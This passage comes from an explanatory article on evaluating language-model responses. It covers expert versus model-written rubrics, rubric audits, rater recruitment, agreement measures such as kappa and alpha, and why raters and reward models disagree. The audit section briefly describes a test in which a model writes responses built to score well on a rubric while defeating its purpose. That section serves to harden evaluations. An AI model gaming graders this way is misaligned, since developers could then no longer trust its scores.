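On the full set, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models either the experts' rubrics or rubrics the models had written themselves. Accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with the experts' rubrics. GPT-5.1, for example, went from 54.6% to 82.9%. Using more computation to generate up to 32 rubrics per prompt brought almost no improvement. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two of the experts' items per prompt, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric of its own. The newest models tested are from early 2026, and later ones may write better criteria.

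One example shows what the generated rubrics missed. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but does not give an interest rate. The experts' items check whether the response notices the missing rate and asks for it. The generated items are written as if the response should contain a calculation, and they check whether it is right. A judge using the generated items prefers the response that assumed a rate of 3% to the one that asked for the rate.

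Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the experts' items appeared in the generated lists. CheckEval's lists, which start from aspects chosen by people, included 54% of them, and TICK's included 26%. Around 70% of the items from both methods matched nothing the experts had written. Zhang and colleagues call these items hallucinations, although some may be reasonable criteria that the experts left out. But the low accuracy suggests that many of them were distractions.

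In Zhang and colleagues' study, generated rubrics usually helped a little compared with having no rubric, but the ones that Shen and colleagues' model wrote from the prompt alone did harm. The choice of response pairs may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues picked many pairs where a good appearance would mislead a judge, and even a mediocre checklist can help with these by drawing the judge's attention to something else.

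The success of the human-written rubrics may not carry over to insightfulness. A senior reviewer combined the work of two experts on each prompt and removed items that seemed subjective or ambiguous, so the rubrics mostly contain criteria that experts could agree on. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that yes/no items may not capture quality well in tasks like creative writing.

### General and question-specific rubrics

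*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested whether more specific criteria help models judge responses, using questions from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Several Qwen models had to tell a physician's response from a bad one with no rubric, with five general criteria such as accuracy and communication quality, with 37 criteria shared by clusters of similar questions, or with the physicians' criteria for the particular question. The question-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy, and the cluster-level criteria also did better than no rubric. With coarser criteria, the judges often passed both responses, which produced many ties.

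Dhole and Agichtein's method of making the bad responses favours specific criteria. A model wrote them to satisfy rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Such a response may be clear and polite but miss the patient's problem, which a criterion about communication quality won't detect. A general criterion might have been enough if the two responses had differed mainly in clarity.

Physicians can't write criteria for every question a chatbot receives, so Dhole and Agichtein had a model, Qwen3-14B, write them after reading the rubrics for 20 similar questions. A judge's scores using these criteria had a correlation of 0.55 with its scores using the physicians' criteria. The correlation was 0.47 when the 20 examples came from random questions and 0.43 with no examples. However, the new criteria were more repetitive. For a question about complications in childbirth at a small rural clinic,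 one item rewarded recommending a transfer to a better-equipped hospital, and another penalized failing to stress the need for one.

Borrowing checks from the rubrics for similar questions will probably help more with readability than with insightfulness. Explanations of why bread goes stale and why it goes mouldy can be clear or unclear in much the same ways, but the rubric for the mould question won't include the point about crystals forming just above freezing.

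### Auditing a rubric before use

Since a plausible rubric can make a judge worse, it needs testing before anyone relies on the scores. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, describe an audit for rubrics that developers reuse across many prompts. It covers four properties:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Structure | Three models check that each criterion covers one behaviour, does not contradict itself, has clear limits, and is concrete enough to judge from the prompt and the response. |
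| Stability | Several judges apply the rubric, one judge applies it repeatedly, and a judge applies reworded versions. The results should stay nearly the same. |
| Fit to preferences | A judge with the rubric predicts which of two responses people preferred, on pairs that played no part in writing the rubric. |
| Resistance to gaming | One model writes responses meant to score well while defeating the purpose of a criterion. Another, which does not see the scores, checks whether the high-scoring ones really do so. |

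Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods, including their own, and none did best on every test. Higher agreement between judges did not guarantee that a rubric was harder to game. Rubrics from Inverse Constitutional AI, which condenses preferences into principles, had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement) of 0.56 between judges, among the highest in the study, but 52% of the attempts to game a criterion succeeded. Rubrics from Auto-Rubric had an alpha of only 0.32, but 30% of the attempts succeeded. The exact rates are uncertain, because human annotators confirmed only 73% of the cases the checking model had flagged.

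The audit also suggests ways to improve rubrics. Some criteria separate responses without helping to identify the better one. For example, the longer response may win only about half the time. When Roy and colleagues selected criteria by how often they favoured the preferred response, the accuracy of their rubrics rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. To make criteria harder to game, they narrowed the conditions under which a criterion applies or added a clause about what not to reward. This lowered the success rate of gaming attempts from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only from 0.53 to 0.52.

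A question-specific criterion applies to only one prompt, so it can't be tested on thousands of preference pairs. A developer can still try it on a handful of responses, including a dull but correct one and an impressive but empty one. For the bread question, "Does it go beyond the obvious?" would fail on structure, because the response alone doesn't show what is obvious to the reader. The item about bread staling fastest just above freezing would pass on structure and probably on stability, but it would fit preferences badly if readers preferred the response about rice. The item about a cause that explains something else would do better on both counts, but a response could satisfy it with the cold garage example. Requiring the further example to involve a different food or appliance would exclude the garage example and still allow the rice example.

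## Collecting human ratings and measuring agreement

A developer can find out whether a rubric works by having several people apply it to the same responses without consulting one another. Their scores also become the standard for testing a feedback model. How far anyone can rely on that standard depends on who gave the scores and under what conditions.

### A procedure for collecting ratings

Measuring agreement requires at least two people to rate each response, and three is common. For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset for training reward models, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with three raters per response and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale.

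Using more raters makes the average score more stable, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates by how much. If the agreement between single raters is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is roughly how well it would correlate with the average of another *k* raters. In FLASK, *r* was 0.36 for insightfulness, so seven raters would give a reliability of about 0.8. For readability, *r* was only 0.09, so about 41 raters would be needed to reach the same reliability.

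A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can add prompts instead of raters, but may still need more raters than expected because each rater brings the same habits to many responses. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

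The raters should resemble the people who will read the responses, at least for readability. A food chemist can't easily tell whether a home baker would follow an answer about bread. Ye and colleagues recruited ten students from KAIST, a South Korean university, whose subjects ranged from chemistry to business. These students were a sensible choice for judging logic and facts, but the English sentences they find hard may differ from those that a typical chatbot user finds hard. For crowdworkers, a screening test helps. *UniSumEval* (2024) required them to pass an English test and have at least 1,000 accepted tasks.

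Raters then work through practice items. Ye and colleagues held a one-hour tutorial. A developer can also have everyone rate the same dozen responses, including some very good and very bad ones, and then discuss the differences, such as whether using the word "amylopectin" is a fault if the next sentence makes its meaning clear. Wang and colleagues found that their raters needed to know whether coherence covered earlier turns of a conversation, and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. The practice scores should not count towards the results, because the rubric may change after the discussion.

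Raters should not know which model wrote a response, and the order of responses should differ from rater to rater. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a study of news summaries, showed summaries in groups of five and shuffled them for each rater. Every group included the article's reference summary, so that raters had a common point of comparison. Wang and colleagues had raters score two responses to the same prompt one after the other, which made the scores reflect the difference between them. But a decent response may lose a point for appearing beside an excellent one, and a feedback model that reads one response at a time doesn't have the other response to compare it with.

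Each aspect needs its own rating. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank research reports and also to judge them on separate metrics. They concluded that overall preferences are good enough for comparing whole systems, but that checking a particular metric requires separate expert ratings. These ratings take a lot of time to collect. Even without the separate metrics, an expert took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports.

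The developer should keep every individual score, because an average of 3 could come from three 3s or from a 1, a 3 and a 5. They should store each score with the rater's identity, the order of presentation, the time taken and a short reason that points to a passage. Raters should also be able to mark an aspect as not applicable, as they could in FLASK.

Some researchers add a second round of rating. For *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), three raters discussed and re-rated any summary on which two of them differed by 2 or more points. This can correct mistakes, but the new scores are not independent. Fabbri and colleagues let their experts see one another's scores in the second round, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The 0.41 is a better estimate of how well a new expert would agree with them.

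### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand but doesn't correct for agreement by chance. Two raters who each give a 5 to 90% of responses and a 4 to the rest, without reading any of them, will agree about 82% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score, then

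κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The two careless raters would get a kappa of about zero. *Fleiss' kappa* is a similar measure for three or more raters, which estimates chance agreement from their pooled scores. In their basic forms, both measures penalize a 4 against a 5 as much as a 1 against a 5. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa gives partial credit when scores are close. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the difference, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

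*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same item, and *D*ₑ is what the average disagreement would be if all the scores were shuffled among the items. Alpha works for any number of raters, even if some ratings are missing. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, for instance by the squared difference between scores or by a measure that uses only their order.

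Suppose two raters score five responses from 1 to 5, and the responses vary widely in quality. Their pairs of scores are (1,2), (2,2), (3,3), (4,5) and (5,5). The raters differ by one point on two responses and agree on the other three, so the average squared difference is 2 / 5, or 0.4. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference over every possible pair of the ten pooled scores. There are 45 pairs and their squared differences add up to 196, so the expected disagreement is 196 / 45, or 4.36. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 4.36, or 0.91.

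Now suppose the same raters score five responses that are all good: (4,5), (5,5), (4,4), (5,4) and (5,5). They again differ by one point on two of the five, so the observed disagreement is still 0.4. But the pool now consists of four 4s and six 5s, so only 24 of its 45 pairs differ, each by one point, and the expected disagreement is 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.53, or 0.25.

| Measure | Spread-out responses | Good responses only |
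|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.91 | 0.25 |

This effect is called *restricted range*. The raters' scores were equally close to each other both times, but the responses in the second set differed less from one another.

The alpha of 0.25 reflects a real limitation of these ratings. They give little indication of which of the five good responses is best, because the raters' differences are almost as large as the differences between the responses. Alpha measures how well the ratings tell these particular responses apart, while the average difference in points shows how far apart two raters typically are.

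Five items are also far too few to give a stable alpha. Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how much alpha could vary, recalculating it on thousands of random resamples of the items. *ProactBench* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.69 with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.76.

Restricted range can be extreme in real data. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* reanalyses 1,600 summaries that Fabbri and colleagues collected. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86% of them. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would match the experts' median 86% of the time, but its alpha would be just below zero because its scores would not distinguish between summaries.

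The study's two real judges also had negative alphas for fluency (−0.38 and −0.19 on the full set). They were harsher than the experts and matched their score on only 13% and 25% of the summaries. Yet their rank correlations with the experts were positive, at 0.25 and 0.30. The judges could partly tell which summaries were more fluent but scored nearly all of them too low. A negative alpha can therefore come from a difference in strictness, even when raters partly agree on the order.

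### FLASK's human study

Ye and colleagues measured human agreement on each of their twelve skills. They collected responses to 200 prompts from GPT-3.5, Google's Bard, and two small open models, Vicuna and Alpaca. Three of the ten labellers scored each item on the skills that GPT-4 had chosen for the prompt. The researchers also ran GPT-4 as a judge three times, with random sampling so that its scores could vary, to see how well it agreed with itself.

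| Skill | Alpha between people | Alpha between GPT-4's three runs | Correlation between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.896 |
| Metacognition | 0.581 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| Logical robustness | 0.569 | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Commonsense understanding | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.816 |
| Harmlessness | 0.552 | 0.738 | 0.755 |
| Logical efficiency | 0.500 | 0.776 | 0.640 |
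| Completeness | 0.467 | 0.794 | 0.656 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.784 | 0.747 |
| Insightfulness | 0.363 | 0.685 | 0.587 |
| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.656 | 0.507 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.329 | 0.223 |
| Overall | 0.488 | 0.835 | 0.732 |

The last column is higher than the first in every row, but this doesn't mean that people agreed with GPT-4 more than with one another. Differences in strictness lower alpha but don't affect the Pearson correlation in the last column.

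Ye and colleagues conclude that the skills they group under user alignment (readability, conciseness and harmlessness) are more subjective than logic and background knowledge. The table supports this only in part, because people agreed more on harmlessness than on factuality, even though factuality depends little on taste.

GPT-4's own scores suggest that restricted range could explain the low figure for readability. Its averages for the eight models mentioned earlier were all above 4.5 for readability, but ranged from 2.57 to 4.22 for logical correctness. GPT-4 also agreed poorly with itself on readability, with an alpha of 0.329 across three runs. Differences in taste can't explain this, because all three runs used the same model and prompt. If nearly every response deserves a 4 or a 5 and the rubric barely distinguishes the two, a little randomness is enough to lower alpha.

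Harmlessness averages were also near the top (4.46 to 4.92), yet people still reached an alpha of 0.552. Scores with the same average can have very different spreads. If an aspect averages 4.7 and every score is a 4 or a 5, the expected squared difference is about 0.42. If the same average comes from many 5s and a few 1s, it is about 2.22. Harmlessness may be closer to the second case, with most responses safe and a few seriously harmful. Readability is probably closer to the first.

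A better reason for doubt is that the averages came from GPT-4's scores. Ye and colleagues noticed that their human labellers gave more middle scores than GPT-4, so the human scores for readability may have been more spread out. The human study also included Alpaca, generally the weakest of its four models, which was not among the eight models used for the averages.

The labellers' individual scores would mostly settle whether the low alpha came from restricted range or from real disagreement about what is readable. An alpha of 0.089 means that the observed disagreement was 91% of the disagreement expected by chance. If the expected squared difference was 0.5, the observed one was about 0.46, so the labellers were usually within a point of each other and restricted range would be the main explanation. If the expected squared difference was 2, the observed one was about 1.8, so the labellers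 were typically more than a point apart and really did disagree.

In a new experiment, researchers could also widen the range of responses by adding versions with the sentences shuffled, the jargon doubled or the explanations rewritten for children. If alpha rose sharply, that would show that the raters share a standard for large differences, but they might still be unable to rank several well-written responses.

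Restricted range probably accounts for much of the low agreement on readability, though the published figures aren't enough to determine how much. It is a weaker explanation for insightfulness, because GPT-4's averages for that skill were in the middle of the scale, where scores have room to vary. The agreement of 0.363 therefore more likely reflects differences in raters' opinions or in how they read the rubric.

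### Agreement by aspect in other studies

Wang and colleagues report the standard deviation of their scores, which lets us check for restricted range. Their raters scored responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa with quadratic weights, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected squared difference. The expected squared difference is roughly twice the square of the standard deviation, so we can use kappa and the standard deviation to estimate how far apart the raters were. The last column of this table gives that estimate for the final data.

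| Attribute | Kappa at first | Kappa in the final data | Standard deviation | Estimated average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Coherence has a much lower kappa than helpfulness, but by this estimate the raters were closer together on coherence. Nearly all the responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so even small differences between raters were large relative to the differences between responses. The estimate is rough. If the standard deviations describe scores already averaged over three raters, the figures for helpfulness and coherence are both about 0.8. Either way, restricted range can explain the whole gap between the two kappas. Since coherence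 is close to readability, this makes it more likely that something similar happened in FLASK.

The rise in kappa from the first column to the second partly reflects filtering. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, which probably improved the ratings, but they also kept only the three raters who agreed most on each response, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped responses whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. These steps removed about half of all the annotations. The 0.791 for helpfulness describes only the remaining ratings, and two people chosen at random would agree less. For a subjective aspect, such filtering may remove sound minority opinions along with careless ratings.

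Agreement can also be misleading when raters share a misunderstanding. Fabbri and colleagues had five crowdworkers and three experts rate each summary on coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers' alpha was 0.49, higher than the experts' 0.41 in the first round, but the correlation between the two groups' average scores was close to zero. The crowdworkers gave similar scores on all four aspects, which suggests they were rating each summary as a whole. For example, one summary included the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency because it was clumsy but accurate, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2.

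Some studies find high agreement on qualities that sound subjective. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) reports alphas between 0.68 and 0.84 for seven aspects of meeting summaries. Agreement was highest on factuality and lowest on whether a summary suited the reader's level of knowledge. *TRIDENT AND SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.719 for fluency, from four native speakers who rated 800 Hindi texts on a scale with only three levels. The paper's collection includes texts with deliberate misspellings and stray spaces. If the 800 included some of these, the texts varied much more in fluency than the responses FLASK's labellers rated varied in readability.

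### Comparing figures from different coefficients

The agreement figures for Hindi fluency and for readability in FLASK can't be compared directly, because the texts and scales differ, and one figure is a kappa while the other is an alpha. The eightfold difference between them therefore doesn't show that Hindi fluency is eight times as objective.

The Hindi study shows how much the choice of coefficient can matter. For factuality, Fleiss' kappa was 0.543 and alpha was 0.776. By kappa, the raters agreed much more on fluency than on factuality, while by alpha (0.769 for fluency) they agreed about equally. The likely reason is that factuality had five levels and kappa counts near misses as full disagreement. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) explains its own gap the same way. But this can't fully explain the Hindi results, because the coefficients also differed when the raters guessed whether a person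 or a model had written each text (kappa 0.543, alpha 0.671). With only two possible labels, there are no near misses, so the coefficients should be nearly equal. The two calculations may have treated the data differently in some other way.

Kappa can rank pairs of raters differently from raw agreement. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people rated the relevance of engineering documents from 0 to 2. Raters 1 and 3 gave the same score 76.7% of the time, and raters 2 and 3 did so 77.2% of the time, but kappa was 0.51 for the first pair and 0.36 for the second. With quadratic weights, the kappas rose to 0.69 and 0.49.

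Other agreement measures, such as the r*wg(j) index, use a different baseline. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected two ratings for each of 8,617 texts on informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. The texts covered six languages and tasks such as translation and summarisation. Agreement on this index was 0.84 overall and 0.80 for clarity.

This index compares the spread of the scores for an item with the largest spread the scale allows, whereas Krippendorff's alpha compares it with the spread of the scores that raters actually gave. If complete disagreement means that one rater gives a 1 and the other a 5, the largest squared difference is 16. Both sets of responses in the worked example would then score 1 − 0.4 / 16, or 0.98, though their alphas were 0.91 and 0.25. Two raters who differed by one point on every item would score 0.94. The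 index is therefore unaffected by restricted range, but it can be high even when the ratings barely distinguish one text from another. The average score here was 4.33 out of 5, so an alpha for the same ratings might be much lower than 0.84.

*UniSumEval* used a less common coefficient, Gwet's AC1, for a task in which one label was far more frequent than the other, because AC1 is less sensitive to such imbalance. Any agreement measure is easier to interpret if the study also gives the raw agreement, the average difference in points and the distribution of scores for each aspect.

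All of these coefficients describe agreement about single responses, but a developer may only need to rank models. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) separately measures how stable model rankings are, using *split-half reliability*, which is the correlation between the results from two independent halves of the ratings. Averaging over many responses cancels much of the noise in single scores, so a readability rating with a low alpha could still give a stable ranking of models, provided that the models differ in readability.

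## Why people disagree about insight and readability

Two people may score the same response differently because one misread the rubric, got tired, marks more harshly, knows the subject better or likes a different style. Some of these causes are measurement errors that a developer should fix. Others are real differences between readers, and removing them makes the scores look more certain than they are.

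Having raters score some responses twice, a few weeks apart, helps to distinguish errors from real differences between them. Suppose two raters' readability scores for the same response have an average squared difference of 1.0, and each rater's first and second scores have an average squared difference of 0.6. Then 0.6 of the disagreement is inconsistency, which would exist even if the raters had identical standards. If one rater's scores are also half a point higher on average, their difference in strictness accounts for another 0.25 (0.5 squared). The remaining 0.15 comes from particular responses that one rater likes more than the other does. This calculation assumes that the raters are equally consistent and have forgotten their first scores. If they remember them, it underestimates the inconsistency. Most of the studies below rely on less direct evidence.

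### Strict, cautious and tired raters

Strict raters give lower scores than other raters to the same responses. If one rater scores three responses 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their scores correlate perfectly, but Krippendorff's alpha is only 0.55. Subtracting each rater's average from their scores raises alpha to 1. This correction can go wrong if the raters scored different responses, because a rater who got worse ones will look strict. It also removes a real difference if one group of readers finds every response hard to follow.

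Cautious raters avoid the ends of the scale, so their scores have an unusually small spread. A developer can rescale each rater's scores to a common spread, but this can't separate a decent response from an excellent one if the rater gave both a 3. Ye and colleagues suspect that avoiding extreme scores, together with fatigue, lowered agreement between raters in FLASK. The raters had to check computer code and other specialist material, which is tiring. Ye and colleagues suggest helping raters by retrieving documents for checking facts and highlighting relevant passages. Highlights save effort, but they also steer raters towards the same sentences, which could raise agreement without improving judgement.

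Signs of fatigue include very fast ratings and agreement that falls towards the end of a session. Long responses may make fatigue worse. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of texts, including rare words, hedging and typing errors, as predictors of disagreement between human coders, and found a statistically significant effect only for length. Longer texts may tire people, or may contain more to disagree about.

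When people disagree, carelessness is hard to rule out as a cause. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length and the other from a model without that training. The students chose the better story overall and on five aspects, such as empathy and narrative complexity. Any two students made the same choice 52 to 59% of the time, depending on the aspect. Guessing would give 50%.

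The researchers checked whether the students had paid attention. The students' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, and leaving out any one student changed the overall result by at most 4.1 percentage points. Neither check rules out guessing, because a person can read for several minutes and then guess, and leaving out one of seven guessers would not change the average much. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven students agreed, but guessing would produce about one such pair in 60. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%, which is better evidence that they weren't all guessing. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large over 60 pairs, so at least some of the disagreement was a stable difference between readers.

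### What divides raters in preference data

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of responses to mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, people scored the helpfulness of each response in about 12,000 pairs. The researchers treated a one-point difference between a person's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They included the ratings that HelpSteer2's makers had filtered out.

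People were divided on 39% of the pairs of responses in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. A pair counts as divided if people preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one person who significantly preferred it.

The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. Their Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, so assigning causes took some judgement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

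| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
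| Errors | False or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect raters' individual preferences, not mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses. If one response is much longer than the other, the disagreement will look like one about length even if a rater clicked at random, and none of the ten causes covers careless rating. The table also omits pairs on which people agreed, so it can't show whether differences in length are less common among those pairs. It is better evidence of what people could reasonably disagree about than of how much disagreement is due to taste.

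### Ambiguous requests, unequal knowledge and taste

An underspecified prompt can make raters disagree about what the user wanted. In HelpSteer2, one user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In a study by Cao and colleagues, a user asked "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" One response played along and the other corrected the sum. All seven human raters found the playful response funnier, and four of the five who chose an overall winner preferred it. Eleven of the 21 model judges preferred the correction.

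Raters sometimes disagree because they interpret the request differently, which is clearest from their written reasons. A developer can tell raters what the user wanted, or leave out prompts that raters mark as ambiguous. But users do write ambiguous prompts, and a test without them won't measure how well a model handles ambiguity.

People disagree about both qualities partly because they know different amounts about the subject. In MultiPref, a user who had overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" asked for an explanation, and one response mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. A physicist would follow this easily, but the user might not. Knowledge affects insightfulness even more directly, because an insight has to be new to the reader. The bread answer is therefore less insightful to the food chemist than to the home baker.

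To find out whether prior knowledge affects insightfulness scores, a developer can ask raters whether they already knew the main point of each response. If the raters who already knew it give lower scores, prior knowledge explains part of the disagreement. The rubric can then name the intended reader, or the developer can recruit people like that reader. But intended readers may not notice when a claim is false. For example, a home baker may be impressed by the false claim that drying out plays no part in bread going stale. One solution is to have experts check the facts and intended readers score the insight.

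Differences in taste show up when a person leans the same way across many prompts, like the student who chose 80% of the reasoning models' stories. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among raters who compared scientific texts with versions rewritten by a language model. Some clearly found the human versions more trustworthy and authentic, and others strongly preferred the rewritten ones. The raters found most of the questions hard because they were subjective, but had no such difficulty judging clarity.

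Training can teach raters to ignore their tastes, but their scores will then no longer show what they like. Scoring length and format separately is often better, because a dislike of bullet points then doesn't lower the readability score. This works only if raters can judge each aspect on its own, and some people do find text with bullet points easier to read.

### How reward models treat divided cases

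Developers commonly train a reward model on the majority's choice, which hides how close the vote was. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models' scores still reflect disagreement. They trained several reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They trained one of these on combined ratings to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. The table shows the average difference between the scores it predicted for the two responses in a pair.

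| How people judged the pair | Predicted gap |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.86 |
| Divided | 1.22 |
| Divided, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

When people disagreed most strongly about a pair of responses, the model's scores were more like those for a clear win than those for a tie. Training on every individual rating made the score gaps smaller but did not help the model distinguish the pairs people disagreed on from the rest.

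Zhang and colleagues then trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. One version predicted an average and a spread, and another predicted how likely a rater was to give each score from 1 to 5. The researchers measured how well the models identified pairs where some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, with 0.5 being guessing and 1 being perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The version with an average and a spread scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the version with five probabilities scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Both versions predicted people's preferences about as accurately as ordinary reward models did. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text, but these models still missed much of it.

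Judges that compare responses directly were overconfident too. On MultiPref, a judge with a widely used prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs on which they agreed, but in only 42.6% of pairs that most people called a tie. When a prompt was ambiguous, the judge also consistently scored responses that covered several interpretations higher than those that asked the user to clarify, with averages of 8.48 and 6.94 out of 10.

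Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, because judges may penalise a model for a reasonable policy. That makes sense for ranking models on overall ability, but it would be a poor way to test insightfulness because it could remove the prompts on which readers disagree most about what counts as an insight.

### Different priorities

People can also see the same qualities in two responses but disagree about which qualities matter. *JudgeProfile* (September 2026) studies this by separating *perception* (how a judge compares the responses on each attribute) from *prioritization* (how much weight the judge gives each attribute in the overall choice).

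Cao and colleagues drew their 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Twenty-one language models compared the responses in each pair on 87 attributes, in both orders, and only answers that stayed the same counted. This took 182.7 million calls. The main analysis left out two small models that usually picked whichever response came second. Among the other 19, judges that chose different winners agreed on attributes 85.9% of the time.

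The researchers also asked seven people to judge 23 of the pairs, including 21 on which the models had disagreed. On those 21, any two people agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. In one pair, the responses answered a user who couldn't decide between two kinds of stand mixer. All seven found one response more concise and the other more vivid, but three preferred the more concise one, three preferred the more vivid one and one had no preference.

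The workout example, which split the judges 8 to 11, shows how people can prefer a useful response to a more insightful one. Response A said that the best routine depends on a person's weight, fitness and training history, and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer. Every judge with a consistent view found it more insightful than Response B, which listed exercises such as squats and chin-ups. Six of the seven people preferred B, though Cao and colleagues did not ask them which was more insightful.

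When two judges had clear verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. A judge's weights hardly changed when estimated from a different half of the data, but the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

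A developer who needs one overall score can set the weights explicitly, but someone still has to decide whose priorities the weights should reflect. Cao and colleagues found that adjusting the weights brought the judges closer to a chosen standard.

### Vague criteria

Priorities can also affect a single aspect if its definition covers several things. Here is how often Cao and colleagues' 21 judges agreed on which response had more of an attribute, when both gave a consistent answer:

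| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Organisation | 94.0% |
| Verbosity | 93.2% |
| Linguistic complexity | 92.2% |
| Insightfulness | 90.0% |
| Formatting | 85.3% |
| Clarity | 82.1% |
| Readability | 72.7% |

The judges largely agreed about which response was better organised, wordier and more complex, but much less about which was more readable. Readability probably combines several qualities, as an overall judgement does. One judge may care most about organisation and another about simple language, and a one-word criterion doesn't specify how to balance the two. People could easily disagree for the same reason, though these figures come only from models.

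When a criterion is vague, raters typically give reasons about different features of the text. Developers can see this only if they collect those reasons. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, reports that its researchers struggled to assess the labels because they didn't know what the annotators had focused on. It also cites earlier work in which agreement was lowest when a text only implied an attitude. Insight may be hard to judge for a similar reason, since responses rarely identify which of their points are supposed to be new.

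Splitting readability into organisation and plain language would probably raise agreement. It would not settle how much each matters to a reader.

### Why studies of aspects conflict

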